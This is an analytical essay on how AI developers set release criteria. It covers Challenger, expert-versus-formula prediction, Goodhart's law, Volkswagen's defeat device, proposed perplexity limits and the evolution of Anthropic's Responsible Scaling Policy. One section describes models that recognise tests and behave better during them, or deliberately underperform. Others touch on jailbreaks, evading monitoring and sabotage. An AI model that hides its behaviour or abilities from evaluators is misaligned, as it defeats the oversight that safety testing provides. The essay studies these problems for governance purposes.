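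NASA had seen damaged O-rings for years. Since 1982, it had classed the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight on which the damage reached a second ring, it placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the booster project's manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had imposed these constraints and regularly waived them. The commission described an agency under pressure to keep to its schedule, with managers who ignored rules and warnings.

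The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct, but changed her mind while working in the archives. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how the supposed violations turned out to follow NASA's rules. A launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that the review had justified.

Vaughan argues that the standard had moved. When O-rings were damaged on a flight, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The first time they did this, they set a numerical limit. After the shuttle flew and returned, the decision became a precedent for accepting damage on later flights. Managers and engineers gradually accepted more erosion, in what Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment". The engineers who opposed the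 final launch had written the earlier risk assessments. NASA's review process did not correct the drift, because the lowest level had thick files and day-long arguments, but the top level received only two pages and a ten-minute discussion.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) objects that Vaughan's account turns irresponsible choices into a routine mistake. Allinson points to evidence in Vaughan's own book that NASA's leaders purposely weakened its internal safety system, and adds that the agency had picked the booster design that ranked last of four on engineering merit. The reasoning behind the precedents was also bad. NASA claimed a safety margin of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way through a ring. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, replied that if a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has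 no safety margin, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

Feynman also put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per launch, whereas NASA's management claimed 1 in 100,000. If Feynman was right, there was a 79 percent chance of getting through the 24 flights before the accident safely, so those flights were weak evidence that the O-rings were sound. Several releases without a catastrophe are likewise weak evidence that an AI developer's models are safe. If the developer compares each new model with the last and accepts 10 percent more risk each time, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although nobody approved a large increase.

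Vaughan and Allinson disagree mainly about blame. In both accounts, NASA's limit changed with the damage it was supposed to control. Feynman's criterion counts any erosion as a failure because the design allows none. That criterion would not have changed with the damage, and NASA could have adopted it before the first flight.

NASA already had a numerical limit, formal reviews and signed waivers, but the manager who imposed the launch constraint could also lift it. Allinson notes that senior managers later testified they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance. Requiring those managers to sign a waiver with the engineers' objections attached might have prevented the launch.

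The night before the Challenger launch also shows why the burden of proof matters. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe. A rule against launching outside the range of past experience would have required the managers to show that it was safe.

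Such a rule has to exist before the day of the launch, and it has to cover the right quantity. The Presidential Commission also heard from Charlie Stevenson, who had measured temperatures around the launch pad. He did not report the readings because none had crossed a red line. No launch requirement covered the temperature of that part of the booster. Fixed criteria can miss a danger like this, and people can also game them.

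### Do rules predict better than experts?

The people in these cases all had a stake in the answer. Other research compares simple rules with the judgment of experts who have no reason to prefer one result. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of predicting an outcome from the facts of a case. In the clinical method, a person thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction.

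The psychologist Paul Meehl began the debate with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a review of about 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas on questions such as which prisoners would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies in medicine and psychology. The mechanical method was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well. A formula has the advantage of giving the same answer whenever the facts are the same, which people often fail to do.

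These studies are hard to apply to AI release decisions because they cover judgments that people make repeatedly and whose outcomes they eventually learn. A parole board can find out which prisoners reoffended, and a statistician can use thousands of old cases to decide how much weight each fact deserves, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

A pass mark for a frontier model therefore differs from Meehl's formulas. When the developer in the earlier example set its limit at 50 correct answers out of 100, it had no record of which scores had led to disaster, so experts had to choose the number. The fixed rule is also expert judgment, made earlier and with less information. The research on prediction gives no reason to expect it to be more accurate about catastrophes than judgment made after the results are in. Its advantage has to come from the timing, because the experts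 chose the number before they had a launch to protect or a result to explain away.

The research applies better to the smaller questions within a release decision that do have answers. A developer can find out whether a filter stopped an attack, or whether a model's score on a set of biology questions predicts how much it helps novices in a laboratory study. It could ask its experts to forecast such results, compare their forecasts with those of a simple formula, and use whichever did better. Attacks on filters would provide plenty of cases. Laboratory studies are slow and expensive, so gathering enough of them might take years.

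Meehl also described an exception. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare for any formula to include, but it outweighs everything else.

In the earlier example, the discovery that planning software let the model repair laboratory procedures is close to a broken leg. It shows directly that the model can do something the test was meant to detect, so a good rule would allow for it. The competitor's score of 58 is less like a broken leg. It may affect how much risk the release adds, but rivals launch models so often that a panel that made an exception for each launch would rarely apply its rule.

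## How do fixed criteria fail?

Experts can choose a bad pass mark even if they set it before a launch is at stake. Once they announce it, everyone who has to meet it can look for the easiest way to do so.

Fixed criteria fail in four main ways. People may learn to satisfy the measure without reducing the danger. A developer may fix the pass line but not the test procedure. The test may measure the wrong thing, either from the start or after models become too capable for it. A model may behave differently in a test than in use.

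### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it for control. If a government restrains one measure of money because it has tracked spending in the past, banks and their customers can move business into forms that the measure leaves out. Goodhart's law now usually refers to the wider problem that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to improve the number.

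The hypothetical developer whose model must get fewer than 50 of 100 biology questions right could meet that criterion by removing the relevant papers from the training data, which might take months and would make the model less useful to a weapon-maker. It could also meet the criterion by spending an afternoon training the model to answer vaguely whenever a question resembles those in the test.

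A fixed criterion can fail without trickery. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 53 percent on a test where lower scores indicate greater safety, and releases the version with the lowest score. If the scores differ only by independent random errors, the lowest will average about 44 percent. The team will have picked the luckiest version, which is no safer than the others.

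Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides a diesel car could emit and checked the limit in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, and turned the emission controls fully on during the test and down on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. Volkswagen had put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

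The emission limit was reasonable, but Volkswagen knew exactly when it would apply. The cheating came to light after researchers at West Virginia University put portable analysers in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A broader American rule banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal use, so the EPA could act against cars that had passed the numerical test. The European Union began to require road tests for new models in 2017, but at first it let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road.

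An AI developer can make a fixed criterion harder to game by keeping some test questions secret from the people who train the model and by adding a general ban on training to the test. It can also write the criterion on the assumption that someone will try to escape it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take this approach to limits on the computing power companies use to improve AI. Their definition has to keep working even if companies relabel their activities, and they would rather count some harmless work as capability research, and so restrict it, than let real capability research escape.

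Holistic judgment helps by giving staff no single number to aim at, but they can still learn which arguments persuade a panel of executives. After a few releases, they may prepare those arguments before looking at the evidence. Nobody can measure this behavior the way the West Virginia researchers measured exhaust gas.

### A fixed line and a loose procedure

Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it solves fewer than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The model has a 15 percent chance of solving each task in one attempt, so it passes. If it gets ten independent attempts at each task, the share it solves at least once will be about

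1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80.

The same model scores 15 percent or 80 percent depending on how many attempts it gets. Unless the rule specifies that number, the developer has kept its promise with either score. Two attempts would be enough to put the model over the threshold, at 28 percent.

The size of the jump depends on how the 15 percent is spread across tasks. If a model solves a few tasks every time and has no chance at the rest, extra attempts add nothing.

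| How the model reaches 15 percent | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: 15% chance | 15% | 28% | 80% |
| Half the tasks: 30% chance; the rest: none | 15% | 26% | 49% |
| 15% of the tasks: certain; the rest: none | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A single-attempt score cannot distinguish these three models, although the first is a far more useful tool for a patient attacker.

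The right number of attempts depends on the threat. Someone looking for a way into a computer system can often run a model a thousand times and keep the attempt that works, because a successful attack is obvious. Someone following a laboratory procedure may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong, so the first attempt matters more. The developer should therefore base the number on its threat model and write it into the criterion along with the pass threshold.

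Other test settings matter besides the number of attempts. If outside testers can reach only a version trained to refuse dangerous requests, a low score may reflect the refusals more than a lack of ability. A test of one model working alone may also miss what several can do together. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

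Fixing every setting in advance creates another problem, because users keep finding better prompts and tools. A procedure written in January may underestimate by June what an ordinary customer can get out of the model. The developer could instead promise to test with at least the effort a well-funded attacker would use. That standard would cover new techniques, but someone, usually an employee of the developer, would have to decide what such an attacker would do. Newman and colleagues object to this arrangement at Google, which alone decided how to determine its threshold for cyberattacks, whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it.

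Holistic judgment mostly hides this failure. A good panel might ask for the ten-attempt result, but a panel told only "15 percent" will make the same mistake as one applying a fixed rule. The failure is also harder for outsiders to detect. If the developer has published a pass line and a procedure, a critic can point out that the line would mean something different with ten attempts. Otherwise, the critic may never learn that the number of attempts affected the decision.

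### Tests that miss the danger or wear out

Even a test that everyone runs honestly and in the same way can lose its value once strong models score too close to the ceiling for it to distinguish them. This is called saturation, and it has happened to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Random guessing would score 25 percent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score when MMLU appeared in 2020, with 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93 percent without cheating.

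When a test of dangerous ability saturates, every new model fails it. The developer could apply its strongest safeguards to all of them, which is safe but expensive, and the test would no longer help identify a model that needed even stronger ones. It could also replace the test with a harder one. The new test may well be better, but the developer would have to set a new pass line with a finished model waiting, which early commitment was supposed to prevent.

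Harder tests take longer to build and to mark. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A developer could prepare for this by including a plan for replacing tests in its framework. For instance, it could promise to commission a replacement once a model scores 70 percent on the current test, and to treat the threshold as crossed if the replacement isn't ready in time.

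Developers can only write tests for the threats they have thought of, so some dangers go untested. In the earlier example, nobody had anticipated the laboratory planning software.

To cover such cases, a developer can write the criterion in words, such as "no significant uplift to people trying to build a biological weapon". "Uplift" is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Suppose 50 novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the task with the model and 50 attempt it without, and seven succeed with the model and three without. The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, at 14 percent rather than 6. But the difference is only eight percentage points, and if the model had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large nearly a third of the time. One reader could call the uplift significant because the rate more than doubled, while another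 could say that the study found no significant effect. Anthropic's biology evaluations have produced ambiguous results of this kind. xAI has adopted numerical pass lines on named tests, which remove the ambiguity but cannot cover what the tests leave out.

Holistic judgment has its clearest advantage here, because a panel can respond to a danger on the day someone finds it and can ignore a test that no longer distinguishes between models. But the panel can also call a test outdated because a model has just failed it. A developer could get much of the benefit at less risk by letting the panel use new evidence to block a release that the fixed criteria would allow, but not to approve a model that failed them.

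### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the emissions test, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Its training data include descriptions of AI evaluations, and many test scenarios look artificial. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness.

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. Those from 2026 describe models that sometimes recognise when they are being tested, in some cases more often than their predecessors did. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so counting the mentions gives only a minimum for how often this happens. Some developers have tried to suppress the internal signals associated with recognition, and in some tests the model then behaved worse.

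A little arithmetic shows what this does to a pass line. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in a fraction b of real situations, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well when it does. The rate the testers see is

b × (1 − r).

If b is 2 percent and r is 90 percent, the testers will see harmful actions in 0.2 percent of cases. The model would pass a limit of 0.5 percent, although its true rate is four times as high. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.2 percent figure more precise but no closer to the true rate.

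A model that recognised a test of its abilities could deliberately do badly. Extra training on the task may bring out the hidden ability, but a low score gives the developer no obvious sign that this training is needed.

A panel of executives has much the same problem as a fixed rule, because the transcripts it reads come from the same tests. It can trust them less, but it cannot work out how much less without knowing r. Both approaches need better evidence. Testers can build scenarios from records of real use, and the developer can release the model to a few customers first and watch what it does. A fixed criterion could also include a condition on the test itself, such as counting the result only if the model does little better than chance when asked to sort test scenarios from real ones. This would give limited protection, because a model could also hide its ability to tell them apart.

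### The dispute over perplexity

A proposal for industry-wide limits in late 2026 combined several of these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

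A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first main stage of training. To measure the result, researchers take n tokens of text that the model has not seen and calculate

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on. L is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower loss.

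overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the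 first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity has advantages as a criterion. It is a single number that applies to models of very different strength, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it a better basis for limits than computing power, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Evaluation awareness also probably affects perplexity less than it affects behavioural tests, because the model is only predicting ordinary text.

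Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the drawbacks with his figures.

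First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the second main stage, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training rewards its successes. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz similarly observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

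Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite as soon as a Z appears, even though the model could be extremely capable. A subtler method would be to pick an easily predicted token that makes up one in every 200 tokens and train the model to give it a probability of one in a million. That would add about 0.07 to the loss, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look like one with a loss of 0.83.

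Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code and data, and could retrain the model briefly to see whether its predictions improved. Legitimate differences between companies' methods are harder to handle. If one company divides a text into 1,000 tokens and another divides it into 900, two models that predict the whole text equally well might have losses per token of 0.80 and 0.89. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They are less sure what should count as gaming when a company changes its training objective for other reasons.

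Third, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. If Kaplan is right, companies could increase the danger while complying with the limit. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

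Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would escape the cap. Among open-weight models, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). On that estimate, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies, which might work much harder on the later stages of training if the cap limited the first.

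Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a limit. They think companies that gamed it crudely would probably get caught, and others could then improve the standard. They also think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then make a sudden jump when it was lifted or when one of them broke it. They would prefer to restrict that research as well, and they support the limit only if a reasonable third party applies it.

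Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers the limit is meant to control. But it is harder to set a passing threshold for them, because someone would have to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model in each, and replace the tests as models improved.

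## How did Anthropic's criteria change from 2023 to 2026?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework, and had issued nine versions of it by July 2026. The first version included named tests, a numerical margin and a promise to stop if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models. In 2024 Anthropic gave itself more freedom in judging models, and in 2026 it withdrew most of its promises about how it would respond to bad results.

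| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests named in advance | A case built on the best tests of the moment | Everything relevant, weighed in a Risk Report |
| Timing and margin | Tests every three months, with a sixfold buffer | Assessment at least every six months, with an informal margin | A report every three to six months, with no set margin |
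| Pass line | For autonomy, a score | The model is "sufficiently far" from a capability threshold | The company judges that the benefits justify the risks |
| What follows from a fail | A pause until safeguards are ready | The same, with a wider exception for competitors' conduct | An explanation, and a delay only in certain competitive situations |

### Named tests and a promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own models at ASL-2 because the information they could give about biological weapons was too unreliable to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed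 early signs of being able to replicate itself. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model would meet the autonomy criterion by succeeding at 50 percent of the tasks listed in the policy's appendix, either as it stood or after extra training that cost less than 1 percent as much as its original training. The criterion for biological weapons was much less precise, since Anthropic was still developing the tests with outside experts and conceded that people disagreed about the threat models.

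Anthropic also wanted a warning before a model became dangerous, and set a sixfold margin in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, the warning is set at 100, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. A model with 99 units passes. By the next test it has 396 units and sets off the warning, about a third below the dangerous level. The scheme depends on the testers knowing what a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute would score.

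If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It would not deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe, and it would define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. Anthropic expected these commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

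In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using marginal risk relative to other companies' language models as an excuse. It might lower a model's level if society's defences improved or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but it would not count those models as a source. The fact that they pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to do so.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund (2026) for the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception to the promise. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

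### Version 2.0 and the missed requirements

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons for the October 2024 rewrite, which replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Anthropic argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to practically approve them in advance.

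This made the policy looser in one way and stricter in another. Staff could choose the tests after seeing the model, a freedom that Simmons and colleagues found dangerous in psychology. But under version 1.0, a model passed unless it reached a certain result. Now staff had to argue that the model was safe, and if they could not, the stronger safeguards applied.

Anthropic replaced other numbers with descriptions. It dropped the 1 percent rule for elicitation and required testers to match the effort it expected from real adversaries. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how much further training would improve a model, because it could not confidently predict the right margin. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly. It also turned the autonomy threshold into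 a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing but no longer trigger ASL-3 safeguards automatically, because the company had decided that the abilities it originally listed did not need them.

*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which announced the new version, cites risk management in "other high-consequence industries" as a model. Anthropic borrowed the safety case from those industries. But engineers following IEC 61508 also write down their tests and pass marks before they build the system, a practice Anthropic had just stopped.

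Anthropic's (2026) policy updates page still includes a list from October 2024 of four ways the company had fallen short of version 1.0.

| What happened | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without amending the policy | Reworded the policy to remove the ambiguity |
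| Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer | Changed the requirement |

Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk, which is surely true of the three-day delay. The missing elicitation techniques are more troubling because they included best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and count its best attempt. Leaving this out can make a model look much safer than it is, as in the earlier hacking example. Anthropic had noted the gap in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had badly understated the model's abilities.

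In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule. It may have been right to do so, since a deadline shouldn't encourage hurried testing. But Anthropic had itself missed the requirements, judged the misses harmless and written the easier replacements. Outsiders could at least see this because Anthropic published a list of the misses, which it could not have compiled if version 1.0 had required only suitable tests at suitable intervals.

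### A narrower standard and a precaution

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for AI research in two. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it reached the level below. It said that thresholds did not come in neat groups, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. When it reached ASL-3 less than two months later, it therefore did not have to say what would count as ASL-4.

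ASL-3 security is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it didn't have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion in version 2.2 to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It described this change as a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

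Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model. It said a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards on any dangerous request, was more likely to lead to such use than theft was, and that few employees would be able to steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, although a company can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights. However, it did not depend on anything Anthropic had learned that month, and would have been equally good in October 2024, when the company last rewrote the standard and did not yet have a model that needed to meet it.

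The activation itself is better evidence for pre-commitment. Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer show that the model was far enough below that threshold. Version 2.0 required the stronger safeguards in that case. NASA lacked such a rule the night before the Challenger launch, when the engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous.

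The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, a post explaining the later rewrite, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. Staff treated the safeguards as a launch requirement and built them in advance. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this kind of early preparation when people believe a rule will be followed.

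### What version 3.0 changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, opens by describing a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks".

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Three pairs of entries appear below, and a fourth covers automated research.

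| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| The model helps expert teams make new weapons, with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more kinds of request, and advise governments on early detection | The same argument, at a standard that holds against well-resourced attackers |
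| An AI system with access to sensitive assets carries out sabotage | Describe the system's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that no such sabotage will make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |

Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendations for the first and third dangers, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It no longer has a general duty to pause. It now promises delays only in an appendix on competitors, and only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can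 make that argument about its own risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. For models of any ability, Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily hold back a release in the meantime.

A Risk Report must cover all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It describes the threat models, test results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that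 chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic can now argue from marginal risk, which it had ruled out in 2023. If the argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and list what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic commits to acknowledging a risk that is significant in absolute terms, even when its marginal contribution is small. These are real constraints, but the policy does not define a "major" role.

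Anthropic requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their criticisms. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company calls the arrangement an experiment.

The last addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which Anthropic calls "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to reach them.

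### Anthropic's reasons, and the biology evidence

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed the rule before being forced to stop, which makes the change look less like an excuse for a particular launch but also means the old promise was never tested.

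The policy post gives further reasons. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and American policy turned towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had envisaged for later levels were also more than any single company could achieve alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had described RAND's highest level of security for model weights, designed to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

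The results of the warning tests had also proved hard to interpret. By 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that could be run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those results did not show that the risk was high either, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, developers have also released stronger models.

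The delay matters more when a trial finds that a model gave novices no help, because its successor still might. A slow trial can still show that the risk is high, since the successor to a model that clearly helped novices would probably help them too. This trial did not show that, which is weak evidence that the help was modest, at least for the model it tested.

In September, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have helped develop biological weapons. This is evidence about the number of attempts, but not about how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success. Some of the account holders may also have had innocent purposes.

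This kind of ambiguity is a reason to change the public-alarm part of the plan. It is a weaker reason to drop the pause, because version 2.0 already handled the ambiguity by requiring the safeguards whenever staff could not show that a model was safe. That worked in May 2025. The rule became a problem only at levels where the company could not put the safeguards in place, so the same uncertainty would have stopped it altogether.

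### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, led the development of version 3.0. He argues, among other things, that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. A finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have halted Anthropic's development, so everyone involved in the assessment was under pressure to find that it had not. Without the threat of a halt, he argues, staff can describe the risk more honestly. Williams and Freund accept that the old policy created this incentive. Functional safety addresses the same pressure by giving the verdict to an assessor who does not answer to the project. Anthropic could have done the same and kept the threat of a halt.

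Karnofsky also thinks nobody yet knows enough to choose good binding commitments. A company that guesses wrong can spend its effort on the wrong safeguards, or follow the letter of a rule that its own staff consider pointless. In this view, public goals work better if they are ambitious but achievable, as the classifiers proved to be, unlike protection against the best-equipped states. Karnofsky expects that pausing alone on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist and encourage competitors.

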